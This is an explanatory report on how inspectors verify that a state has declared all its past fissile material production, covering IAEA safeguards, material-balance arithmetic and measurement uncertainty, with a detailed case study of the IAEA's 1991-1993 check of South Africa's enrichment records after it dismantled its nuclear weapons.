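# Verifying that a state has declared all its past nuclear material production

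## What a complete declaration of past nuclear production is

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five of its members as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation affiliated with the United Nations. These checks, called safeguards, combine accounting, measurement and inspection. The state first declares the nuclear material it holds, and inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find.

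Checking that a declaration is complete is fairly simple for a state whose only reactor came under safeguards on the day it opened. It is hard when a state ran reactors and processing plants for years before inspectors arrived, because the inspectors must judge whether the declaration accounts for everything those facilities made without having seen them run.

Even a small amount of missing material can matter. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a first weapon cannot be ruled out, at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the mass needed for an explosion.

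### How the two materials come into being

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant takes in uranium (the feed) and splits it into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and a leftover that is poorer in it, known as the tails. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so two sums have to hold:

feed = product + tails

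uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in tails

Together they give the amount of product:

product = feed × (f − t) / (p − t)

Here f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in feed, product and tails. If a plant uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium to make HEU enriched to 90 per cent, the formula gives about 446 kg of HEU with tails at 0.3 per cent and about 557 kg with tails at 0.2 per cent. The difference contains some 100 kg of uranium-235, or four significant quantities. Estimating a plant's HEU production from its feed therefore requires knowing the share of uranium-235 in the tails rather precisely, but tails are waste, so operators have less reason to measure them carefully.

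Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and then decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239. The amount can be estimated roughly from the heat the reactor has produced. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives a rule of thumb of about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat in reactors that burn natural or slightly enriched uranium and discharge it early. A 30-megawatt reactor that runs three-quarters of the time thus makes just over 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity.

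The plutonium made in a reactor stays in the intensely radioactive fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. An account of past plutonium production therefore has to establish how much the reactors made, how much the reprocessing plant recovered, and how much it left in the waste.

### The initial report

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state must then send the IAEA an initial report on all nuclear material subject to the agreement. The report describes the material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and it is due within 30 days of that day. If an agreement enters into force on 10 April, the report describes the material as of 30 April and is due by 30 May.

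In its initial report, the state must declare the nuclear material it holds on one day, but not how that material was produced. The IAEA uses the report to build an inventory of all nuclear material in the state, whatever its origin, and keeps that inventory up to date. To verify the report, inspectors may go to any location where the report, or an inspection that follows from it, indicates there is material. This is wider access than they get in later routine inspections, but omissions are harder to find because the search starts from the state's own list. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection elsewhere. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the UN Security Council.

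Carlson (2020) explains in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that comprehensive safeguards apply to all of a state's nuclear material, existing and future, and that the IAEA has the right and the duty to make sure none is undeclared. He contrasts these with older item-specific agreements, which cover only the materials or facilities that the parties name. Under comprehensive safeguards, a state must declare even material it made twenty years before the agreement, if that material still exists.

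This is why history comes in. The stock on the day of the report is whatever remains of everything the state ever produced or imported, after use, exports, losses and radioactive decay:

stock today = past production + imports − use − exports − losses and decay

A declaration of past production consists of this longer sum and evidence for each term. If the terms on the right add up to 500 kg and the state has declared 450 kg, the 50 kg difference needs an explanation.

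A declaration is complete if it omits nothing the state had a duty to declare, so not every gap is a violation. Safeguards do not apply to uranium still in mining or ore processing. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium under a weighting formula, and the agency can end safeguards on material so diluted in waste that nobody could practicably recover it. Material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, may also stay outside safeguards for a time.

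### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check a declaration for correctness and completeness. It is correct if the declared material is present in the declared amount and form, and complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared. If a state declares ten drums of uranium oxide, inspectors can test correctness by opening the drums, weighing them and analysing samples, but these checks would not reveal an eleventh drum in another building.

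Until the early 1990s the IAEA mostly checked that known, ostensibly peaceful plants and materials did not serve a weapons programme, which was the job its member states had implicitly given it. After the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had run a large covert programme, partly close to sites that inspectors visited. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea was concealing how much nuclear material it had produced.

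In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, people who worked at the agency in those years describe the change. One recalls a long discussion in the office of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, about whether correctness already implied completeness. The group decided that it did not. Correctness meant that a state had what it said it had. Completeness, as she remembers it, meant that the state had diverted no declared material and had no undeclared material or activities, which is slightly wider than the usual definition. A colleague who headed the inspection team in South Africa dates the shift to the experience of both Iraq and North Korea, and sums up the mood as "Correctness is not good enough".

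These are spoken memories from long after the event, so they should probably not settle who coined the pair of terms or exactly when, but they fit the written record. In 1993 the IAEA started a reform called Programme 93+2, with the stated aim of verifying completeness as well as correctness. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The agency maintains that the comprehensive agreements had always covered undeclared material. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency had lacked the political support and money to look for such material.

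The two checks also differ in how conclusive they can be. Inspectors can prove a violation, for instance by finding the eleventh drum, but they cannot prove that no such drum exists. The Office of Technology Assessment states that compliance "can never be established definitively". Inspectors can therefore reach only a degree of confidence that a declaration is complete, and that confidence depends on how much independent evidence they have and how well it agrees.

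### The material balance

The basic tool for both checks is a sum that any warehouse keeper would recognise:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = inventory difference

The first three terms give the stock expected from the records, and the closing stock is what people find and measure. The IAEA calls the result material unaccounted for (MUF). "Receipts" covers every increase, including plutonium that forms inside a reactor, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including radioactive decay and waste that the operator has measured and thrown away.

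Say a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, takes in 500 kg and ships 495 kg. The books show 45 kg, but the staff stop the plant, weigh everything and find 42 kg. The other 3 kg may still be in the pipes, or may have left in waste that was hard to measure. They may never have existed, if the measurement at the entrance was slightly high. Someone may also have stolen them. The 3 kg difference alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. The calculation can also show an apparent gain. Because the plant can't gain plutonium from nowhere, such a result shows how large the measurement error can be.

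Part of the problem is hold-up, the material that stays behind in equipment, filters and pipework. Cleaning removes some of it, but some is plated onto the walls of fixed piping and stays there until the plant is dismantled. Operators estimate this remainder with models that are less certain than ordinary measurements. The IAEA therefore expects a non-zero result at any plant that handles loose material, and compares it with the combined uncertainty of all the measurements in the sum. For plutonium reprocessing, its benchmark is a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or about 5 kg on the 500 kg in the example. A difference of 3 kg would therefore be unremarkable, while 15 kg would warrant an investigation.

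When nuclear material comes in separate, identifiable objects, inspectors can count them. This is called item accounting, and it can be exact. For example, if a reactor's fuel store holds 200 fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into the core), and 40 arrive and 30 leave, 210 should be there. If the count differs, someone has made a mistake or something is missing. The same logic would apply to AI chips, which are also countable. But counting is reliable only if every item matches its label, and one known way to hide a theft is to replace a real assembly with a dummy. Inspectors therefore also check identification numbers and seals, and take measurements from outside the assembly.

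Bulk accounting tracks gases, liquids and powders by weighing and analysing them. Its error grows with the amount of material that passes through a plant. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1995 that the accounting methods then in use could not give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth a year at plants handling much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. That threshold is consistent with a 1 per cent error. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors contains about 0.9 per cent plutonium, so 100 tonnes hold about 900 kg, and 1 per cent of that is 9 kg, or about one significant quantity.

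A state that took 80 kg from the larger plant every year would still risk detection. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a thief cannot know in advance which way the measurements will err. If they run 80 kg low, an 80 kg theft will show up as a gap of 160 kg, which would probably attract attention. This argument is good for a plant under inspection but seems weaker for one that closed before inspectors came, because a state that writes its account afterwards already knows the inventory difference in its books and can choose what to declare accordingly.

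### Why decades are harder than a year

Past production is harder to verify for several reasons, the most obvious being that errors accumulate. Suppose a modest plant separated 100 kg of plutonium a year for twenty years, with an uncertainty of 1 per cent. That is 1 kg a year, an eighth of a significant quantity. If each year's error is independent, the errors partly cancel, and the total uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of years, to about 4.5 kg. But if a badly calibrated tank read 1 per cent high throughout, the errors add up to 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Decades later, it may be impossible to tell which situation applied.

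Waste adds to the uncertainty. The IAEA's benchmark uncertainty for separate waste stores is 25 per cent. If the same plant lost 5 per cent of its 2,000 kg to waste, the waste would contain 100 kg, give or take 25 kg. That uncertainty alone could hide enough material for three weapons.

At a working plant, inspectors limit such errors by watching the operator calibrate instruments, having the operator measure standards of known composition, taking duplicate samples, and putting seals and cameras on material that has already been measured. They can't do any of this for measurements made in 1975. They have to work from the recorded numbers, however carefully or carelessly the measurements were made, and they can't rule out a shipment that nobody recorded. The records may also be gone. The model agreement requires operators to keep them for at least five years, but a plant may have run for thirty.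 South Africa still had fifteen years of enrichment records when inspectors asked for them, which the IAEA's staff considered lucky.

The Office of Technology Assessment called it an "impracticably high" standard to assure the world that a state had not diverted a single significant quantity since its nuclear programme began. For a sizeable programme, measurement errors alone seem to support this judgment. Investigators can, however, narrow the range of uncertainty and compare sources whose errors are independent.

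### What investigators have to work with

The natural starting point is the state's records, such as operating logs, ledgers, shipping papers and laboratory results. They are the most detailed evidence, and for a reactor they may give the heat output day by day. But the state wrote and kept them, so investigators have to ask whether they are authentic as well as accurate.

Material balances check the records against one another and against what is still on site. If the logs show a certain amount of uranium going into an enrichment plant, the product and the tails have to add up to that amount, for total uranium and for uranium-235 separately. A forger would have to falsify the records of all three streams consistently.

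Nuclear production leaves physical traces that do not depend on written records. Neutrons change the trace elements in a reactor's structure, enrichment tails keep the isotopic composition they had when they left the plant, and reprocessing waste contains residues of the processed fuel. Methods that reconstruct past production from these traces are called nuclear archaeology. They require access to the site, permission to take samples, and traces that have survived.

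Outside observation covers satellite images, intelligence and what suppliers know about their own exports. It is the only source that needs no cooperation from the state, although the IAEA is not an intelligence organisation and relies heavily on what its members choose to share. It is also much easier to see from outside that a plant is running than to tell how much it is making.

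## South Africa, 1991 to 1993: checking the uranium record of a dismantled weapons programme

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons, dismantled them voluntarily and then joined the NPT. Its declaration had to account for an enrichment plant that had run for fifteen years without inspectors. VERTIC (2021), a London organisation that works on treaty verification, describes the check of this declaration as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much fissile material an enrichment programme made outside international safeguards. The circumstances were favourable because the government wanted the IAEA to reach a good verdict, the records had survived, and all the HEU came from a single plant.

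### Six weapons become a store of metal

That plant was the Pilot Enrichment Plant, known as the Y plant, at Valindaba, next to the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria. It ran on a mixture of hydrogen and uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that becomes a gas when heated. The first stages started at the end of 1974, the whole plant was running from March 1977, and the first HEU came out in January 1978. In August 1979 the two gases reacted with each other and stopped the plant. The operators restarted it in April 1980 but could not withdraw HEU again until July 1981. In the second half of 1986 the plant made low enriched uranium (LEU) for test fuel for the Koeberg power station. It closed permanently on 1 February 1990.

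The state body that became the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) completed the first weapon in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms corporation, then built five more at a facility called the Circle, about 15 km from Pelindaba, and made the HEU core for a seventh. All were gun-type devices, which fire one piece of HEU into another. The design is simple but needs a lot of HEU, about 55 kg each in these weapons.

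F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and approved ending the programme that November. On 26 February 1990 he gave written orders to dismantle the weapons, melt down the HEU and return it to the AEC. Stumpf, who headed the AEC and chaired the dismantling committee, recalls (1995) that work on the first weapon began in July 1990 and that the last HEU reached the AEC on the night of 5 to 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT on 10 July, and its safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September, ten days after the last delivery. By then, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), Armscor had decontaminated the Circle and handed its melting and casting equipment to the AEC.

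The government did not disclose the weapons at this stage. Stumpf maintains that it had no duty to, because the treaty applies only from the date of accession and the IAEA's task concerned material and facilities, not programmes that had already ended. He seems to be right on the letter of the safeguards agreement, since an initial report covers what a state holds on one day, and South Africa's report listed the HEU from the weapons. But the secrecy meant that inspectors had to judge the plant's production record without knowing the purpose of about half of its product.

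### The first examination

South Africa sent its initial report on 30 October 1991, describing its stock as of 30 September, as the model agreement prescribes. At their General Conference in September, the IAEA's member states had already asked the director general to verify that the inventory was complete and to report back a year later. In November he appointed a team of senior safeguards staff to carry out the verification.

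The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes what the team asked for. The AEC first offered the operating records of the Y plant. The team did not consider this sufficient, and the AEC then added:

- the Y plant's material accounts and its electricity consumption since 1980
- the records of a second, larger plant, the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant or Z plant, which made LEU for Koeberg
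- the history of all flows of nuclear material, including imports
- the AEC's own yearly figures for material unaccounted for.

Operating records are a useful check on material accounts because the two come from different work. The operating log shows which stages ran, at what settings and for how long, while the accounts show what material came out. Anyone who left 50 kg of HEU out of the accounts would also have to explain what the plant was doing during the months it took to make it. Electricity use provides a further check, since an enrichment plant cannot run without power. However, the data did not go back to 1978 and 1979, so they did not cover the HEU for the first weapon.

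Many of the AEC's other records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require only five years of records. Had the AEC kept only those five years, its files in September 1991 would have gone back to September 1986. By Cochran's count, which is discussed below, the plant made HEU for about 115 months, and only 38 of these fall after that date. There were too many records to read in full, so the team made random consistency checks across the whole set and then studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated.

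Former inspectors recorded by PNNL (the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory) describe how they checked that South Africa's old records were not recent forgeries. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but it allowed the team to take samples of paper and ink. The team passed these to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated them independently and arrived at the same, correct dates. One inspector, who reconstructed fifteen years of operations with hand calculators, says he never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the individual record-keepers.

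The dating is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence. It makes it very unlikely that somebody wrote the records in 1990 or 1991 to fit the declaration. It can't rule out false entries made at the time, but an operator in 1982 had little reason to deceive inspectors whom nobody expected.

The team also analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium. In August 1992 inspectors checked the stocks at the facilities at nearly the same time, which makes it harder to present the same material twice. They left out the SAFARI research reactor, the two Koeberg reactors and the laboratories for handling irradiated fuel, because these had been under older, item-specific safeguards since they were built.

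The AEC had calculated its own inventory differences every year, mostly for the financial auditors, but the team set these figures aside as useless. The AEC had no suitable instruments for measuring the uranium held up in the equipment, and the plant's managers had been unwilling to interrupt production so that staff could drain the condensers.

It calculated its own uranium-235 balances for both enrichment plants instead. Neither closed.

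### What "no evidence" covered in September 1992

On 4 September 1992 the IAEA reported that the team had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. The amounts of enriched and depleted uranium were consistent with the historical records, allowing for the difficulty of evaluating fifteen years of data and the quality of the accounting at the time. The IAEA also mentioned the two discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances, without giving figures, and suggested that the accounting system might have caused them.

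The finding was based on a search that had gaps. The AEC wanted to protect the suppliers of uranium it had imported outside safeguards, so the team never saw the shipping documents. The material balances were also still unresolved. The finding covered nuclear material and facilities, and did not address whether South Africa had made weapons from the material.

Two of the team's visits show how much this left out. The IAEA had received information about Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and asked to see it. There the team found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. The team's hosts said the air force used the building as a store and workshop. The team took environmental samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at the site. South Africa had indeed never carried out a test there,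 but it had drilled shafts for one in the 1970s, and Stumpf writes that in 1987 it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. This was almost certainly the building the team saw.

At Pelindaba the team visited Building 5000, which the AEC described as an abandoned laboratory of its Reactor Development Group for experiments with small chain reactions. The building was empty and had plainly been out of use for years. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, thinks early weapons work probably took place there.

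The inspectors suspected more than they wrote in their report. The head of the team told PNNL that South Africa's later admission came as a relief, "because otherwise we would have to say it". The stock of HEU was too large for its only declared civilian use at home, the SAFARI reactor. Cochran estimates that SAFARI needed about 3.6 kg of uranium-235 a year at 5 megawatts, the power at which it ran in the 1980s. He puts the HEU that South Africa declared at roughly 660 kg of uranium-235, enough to supply the reactor at that rate for about 180 years.

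### The disclosure of March 1993

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the remaining documents on the weapons programme. Staff finished on 23 March, and the next day he told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Two members of the IAEA team happened to be at the AEC working on the completeness question, and they first visited the weapons facilities on 25 March.

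The disclosure gave the inspectors a second task, establishing that the weapons programme was over, but it also helped them check the uranium record by showing where HEU had gone after it left the AEC. The IAEA audited the records of transfers between the AEC and Armscor. The dismantling records for the HEU components were detailed enough to match Armscor's data with the AEC's accounts, and the team concluded that all the HEU the AEC had supplied for weapons had come back and was under safeguards when the agreement entered into force. It reached the same conclusion about the HEU that Armscor had processed into fuel material for SAFARI.

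*Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives figures for this loop that the IAEA did not give. The weapons programme received about 478 kg of HEU, enriched to an average of 87.4 per cent. About 88 kg became scrap, which the programme recycled, about 6 kg were lost, and about 385 kg were in the seven cores at the end. The lost 6 kg contained some 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity.

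The other records were less complete. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme. They told the team they had considered it ordinary metal with little nuclear significance or financial value. The IAEA could check what came back to the AEC at the end, and reported no indication that substantial amounts were missing, but it had no record of what had gone out to compare this with. The gap probably has little effect on the HEU account. A tonne of depleted uranium from the Y plant contains only about 4.6 kg of uranium-235, so unrecorded transfers would have to exceed five tonnes to conceal one significant quantity, and the uranium-235 would be in a form useless for weapons.

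South Africa had also kept no records of how it dismantled the first device or the experimental ones. For the others, the team compared the serial numbers of surviving components with the log books that Armscor had kept for each weapon. South Africa wanted as few people as possible to see these papers, which were in Afrikaans. The head of the team told PNNL that he chose a Norwegian colleague who had lived in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and that the two spent about four days in a vault cross-checking the documents.

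They then had the papers destroyed, because log books and component lists would have helped anyone who wanted to build the weapons again. The teams burned them in the desert. The inspectors' notes went into a safe at the IAEA in Vienna, and the former head of the team no longer knows what became of them. The enrichment plant is better documented, since the AEC gave the IAEA copies of several thousand operating records. But nobody can now repeat the full audit of the weapons side from the original documents.

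### The uranium-235 balance of the Y plant

The discrepancy at the Y plant was the most important open question after September 1992, because that plant had made all the HEU. Neither IAEA report gives the size of the discrepancy. Cochran reconstructed it from figures that South African officials had released and an estimate of the tails that he obtained from other sources.

He starts with the usual two sums for an enrichment plant, but with LEU as a second product. Here F is the feed, H the HEU, L the LEU and T the tails, all in kilograms of uranium, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the stream:

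F = H + L + T

xF·F = xH·H + xL·L + xT·T

Putting the first equation into the second removes the feed and gives the uranium-235 in the HEU:

xH·H = xH × [(xF − xT)·T − (xL − xF)·L] / (xH − xF)

This looks more complicated than it is. For a plant that makes only HEU, the term with L drops out. What remains is (xF − xT)·T multiplied by xH / (xH − xF), and for HEU of 90 per cent that factor is 1.008. So the uranium-235 in the HEU is very nearly the uranium-235 that the tails have lost:

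uranium-235 in HEU ≈ (xF − xT) × T

The feed contained 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and the AEC put the average for the tails at 0.456 per cent. Each tonne of tails had therefore lost about 2.55 kg of uranium-235, which comes to 945 kg for all 370,643 kg of tails.

Cochran subtracted the tails that did not come from making HEU for weapons: 37,000 kg from periods when the plant was filling up and making no product, about 13,900 kg from producing SAFARI fuel, and about 24,700 kg from producing LEU for Koeberg. The remaining 295,000 kg of tails correspond to 843 kg of HEU enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 758 kg of uranium-235.

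The trouble is the precision of the 0.456 per cent. The AEC had measured its HEU carefully because HEU was valuable, and the tails hardly at all because they weren't. Over the years the tails varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. Cochran reports some 600 cylinders, filled in layers, typically five or six to a cylinder; Stumpf speaks of more than 270. Nobody had ever mixed their contents, so a sample from one layer need not represent the rest. The AEC gave the standard deviation of the average as 0.071 percentage points. For the uranium-235 in the HEU this means:

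standard deviation ≈ T × 0.00071 = 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Two standard deviations, the usual margin for a 95 per cent confidence interval, are 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities. The AEC made this figure public. (The abstract of Cochran's paper has 256 kg, but the paper's calculations give 526 kg.) The amount that should exist is therefore 758 kg, plus or minus 526 kg.

The error is large because the calculation subtracts one large number from another. The tails contain about 1,690 kg of uranium-235, much more than the HEU does, so a modest relative error in the tails becomes a large one in the product. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the average enrichment of the tails changes the result by 37 kg. To bring two standard deviations down to one significant quantity, the AEC would have had to know that average to within about 0.0034 percentage points, some twenty times more precisely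 than it did.

South African officials said that the uncertainty of 526 kg was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran concluded that the discrepancy was below 105 kg. He guessed that it was above 88 kg, because otherwise the officials would have said "more than six times", but he acknowledged that it could be smaller. He also inferred that South Africa had declared less HEU than the balance predicted, because otherwise the discrepancy would not have been an issue. If he is right, South Africa declared some 88 to 105 kg less uranium-235 than its tails implied, the equivalent of about four significant quantities.

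The gap is only about 0.4 standard deviations, so it is not statistically significant. It disappears if the true average of the tails was 0.48 per cent instead of 0.456, which would fit the AEC's claim that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails.

But the same arithmetic makes the balance a very weak test of completeness. Suppose an inspector raises the alarm only when the gap is so large that an honest state would reach it one time in twenty. If the standard deviation is 263 kg, a state that had hidden 100 kg of uranium-235, enough for two weapons of the South African type, would trigger the alarm only about one time in ten.

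Cochran adds that better measurements of the tails could have made the gap larger as easily as smaller. He suggested that the United States take up a South African offer to measure the tails more accurately.

### How the gap shrank

At first the IAEA worked from the records instead. Team members made four more visits between September 1992 and September 1993. They re-examined the history of the Y plant period by period, including the times it was idle, and questioned AEC officials about it. According to the IAEA, this substantially reduced the discrepancy and made it reasonable to conclude that the amount of uranium-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with the amount in the feed.

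The report does not specify which corrections mattered most, but Cochran's figures suggest why shutdowns matter so much. When an enrichment plant starts up, it takes in feed and discharges tails for months before it yields any product. The uranium-235 it extracts in that time stays inside as working inventory. The Y plant went through this twice, for 10 months after March 1977 and for 15 months after the accident.

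Cochran had to guess how much material was involved, because he did not know how long the gas took to pass through a stage or how much of the inventory the operators had recovered after the accident. He assumed that each start-up took 7 ± 3 months and arrived at 37,000 ± 16,000 kg of tails. At 2.55 kg of uranium-235 per tonne, the tails would contain about 94 ± 41 kg of uranium-235. This one correction, made by an outsider with rough assumptions, is about as large as the whole gap he inferred. Detailed records of the start-ups could easily have moved the balance by tens of kilograms.

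The AEC also supplied technical reports written while the plant was operating, which described chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and construction materials. Uranium that reacts inside the equipment leaves neither as product nor as tails, so a balance that ignores it will show the loss as missing HEU.

Albright's estimates of how the HEU left the plant show that this was more than a footnote:

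| Form in which the HEU left the Y plant | HEU (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Average enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride for further processing | 515 | 437 | 85% |
| Process filters | 144 | 60 | 42% |
| Powder | 93 | 39 | 42% |
| Blended with imported LEU | 92 | 83 | 90% |
| Blended with domestic LEU | 77 | 28 | 36% |
| Other, including scrap, cold traps and re-estimated amounts | 72 | 30 | 42% |
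| Total | 993 | 677 | 68% |

Nearly a third of the HEU by weight was in filters, powder, scrap and similar residues, which are much harder to measure than a cylinder of gas or a piece of metal.

The IAEA team's other check used the plant's operating records instead of the tails. The team went through many thousands of these records to work out how much HEU the plant could have made, given which stages were running and how they performed. If that amount matched the declaration, the plant could not have made an undeclared surplus. The team found it reasonable to conclude that the possible production was consistent with the declared amounts.

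This is probably the better of the two arguments, because the badly measured tails contribute little to its errors. It still has a margin of error, which the IAEA did not publish. Cochran's estimate of HEU production contains 758 kg of uranium-235, so a 10 per cent error in the capacity would amount to 76 kg, or three significant quantities. The team also had to rely largely on the AEC's own reports for the chemical losses, because no other country had a plant like this one.

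The check also depends on what the plant was fed. Most of the separative work (the usual measure of how much enriching a plant has done) needed to make HEU is done at low enrichment levels. By the standard formula, a kilogram of 90 per cent HEU takes about 160 units of separative work if the feed is natural uranium and the tails are at 0.456 per cent, but only about 57 if the feed is at 3.25 per cent and the tails are at the level of natural uranium. A plant secretly fed with LEU could thus have made nearly three times as much HEU with the same separative work.

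South Africa had imported LEU outside safeguards in 1981 for Koeberg fuel, and the AEC withheld the documents that would have shown how much. The IAEA found no evidence in its samples that imported LEU had gone into the enrichment plants, and the records of what happened to it supported the AEC's account. That account seems reasonable, though the missing shipping papers would have made the evidence for it stronger.

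Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains the 1993 result differently in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014). He writes that the figures agreed because the IAEA could by then add previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. This conflicts with the IAEA's 1993 report, in which the weapons HEU had been back at the AEC and under safeguards since the first day, and the comparison is with the amounts in the initial report. It seems safer to follow the 1993 report here, because it is more specific and was written by the people who did the work. Some HEU was added to the inventory later, but apparently from a different source.

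### What stayed open after September 1993

The first unresolved matter was the Z plant, whose balance had also not closed. The IAEA had given it lower priority and announced in September 1993 that it would turn to the plant next, as far as possible during regular inspections. The lower priority made sense, since Cochran describes the plant as configured so that it could not enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent, and no one can make a weapon directly from such material. Stumpf, writing in 1995, considered the special investigation practically over after the September 1993 verdict, which followed 21 months of checking.

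Checking the Y plant's waste took longer. It was stored on a hill at Pelindaba in thousands of drums, which held old filters, uranium deposits and scrap of various enrichments. The team wanted at least a rough estimate of the drums' contents to close the material balance. This required a random sample, which could include drums that were hard to reach, such as the last one in the last row. One inspector told PNNL that there were also cobras and pythons.

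Albright reports that measuring small quantities of HEU in these drums went on for years after 1993 and led to a revised HEU inventory. He describes the additions as relatively small and does not include them in his own figures.

An earlier revision does appear in them. South Africa stated in 1991 that the Y plant had produced and used about 921 kg of HEU. Albright gives a total of 993 kg and explains that the AEC recovered, identified or measured the additional 70 kg or so after the plant closed. At the average enrichment he gives for this material, it contains about 30 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity.

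The 1991 account was therefore short by about the amount that safeguards are meant to detect. This does not look like concealment, because the material was in scrap, cold traps, powders and filters, some of it probably not worth recovering, and South Africa and the IAEA found it together. But the shortfall does show the limited precision of the IAEA's findings. In 1992 the IAEA had no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, and in 1993 it found the plant's capacity consistent with the declaration. Both findings were compatible with an error of 30 kg of uranium-235 in the declaration.

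South Africa brought an additional protocol into force in September 2002. The nearest thing to a formal closing came in the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2010, nineteen years after the initial report. According to the Belfer Center text, this was the first statement to include South Africa among the states for which the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws this conclusion only if it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities in the state. The conclusion covers the country as a whole and does not separately report the results for the Z plant's balance or the drums.

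### How far the outside estimates help

The two independent estimates of South Africa's HEU differ mostly because they use different units. Albright estimates that the Y plant produced about 990 kg, with an average enrichment of 68 per cent. Cochran estimates that South Africa had 735 kg on hand, plus or minus 53 kg, expressed as the equivalent amount of 90 per cent enriched uranium. Converted in the same way, Albright's total is about 750 kg.

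The agreement is good, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same material. It is less informative than it looks, however, because both estimates start from South Africa's declaration and so will naturally agree with it. Cochran got his 735 kg by subtracting the discrepancy from the amount that the tails implied, which gives back the amount he presumed South Africa had declared. Albright's detailed categories almost certainly come from South African data.

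A more independent comparison uses Cochran's figure before the subtraction. His tails calculation gives 758 kg of uranium-235 in the main HEU production and 36 kg in SAFARI fuel, for a total of 794 kg. Albright's total is 677 kg. The difference of 117 kg is not far from the gap Cochran inferred from the officials' remark, and is again well within one standard deviation of the tails measurement. The comparison therefore supports his reconstruction of the gap, but it does not show whether the uranium-235 was really in the tails.

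Sokolski, in *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), describes a continuing debate over the case between analysts who trust South African officials' claims and analysts who worry about the remaining discrepancies. Both groups can point to the same evidence. If completeness means that inspectors could rule out a missing significant quantity, the investigation did not show it, and could not have, given the condition of the Y plant's tails. It did establish that the declaration agreed with a very large body of genuine contemporary records, which came from people in different jobs and would have been hard for the AEC to adjust afterwards.

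South Africa's cooperation made this possible. It offered visits anywhere and at any time ("within reason", in Stumpf's version), and the IAEA made 22 inspection missions in less than two years. This access mattered mainly because it let inspectors examine the records and the waste, and talk to the people who could explain the records. Access alone would have been of little use for finding a single hidden core, because 55 kilograms of HEU metal has a volume of about three litres and no team could have searched the country for it.

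The rest of the case for completeness depends on judgements about motive. A government that had given up six weapons, shut the plant and then publicly admitted the whole programme would have had little to gain from keeping back material for one or two more. This is a good argument, and probably most of the reason so few people doubt the result, but outsiders cannot check it with numbers. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that the exact amount of HEU is still classified, and that experts estimate the original declaration at around 800 kg. South African officials said they kept the figure secret because the material was all stored in one place. Cochran found this unconvincing even in 1994, since they had already admitted to having at least six bombs' worth.

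## Enrichment plants: what waste uranium and old equipment reveal

Inspectors in South Africa had genuine records and a helpful government, but they could use the Valindaba tails to estimate HEU production only to within hundreds of kilograms. If records are missing or suspect, inspectors need evidence from the uranium or the machinery itself, and enrichment plants hold less of that evidence than reactors do.

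### Why HEU is harder to trace than plutonium

A reactor's neutrons leave a record of its plutonium production in its structure. An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms by weight without any nuclear reaction, and the same machines can make a little HEU or a lot of LEU.

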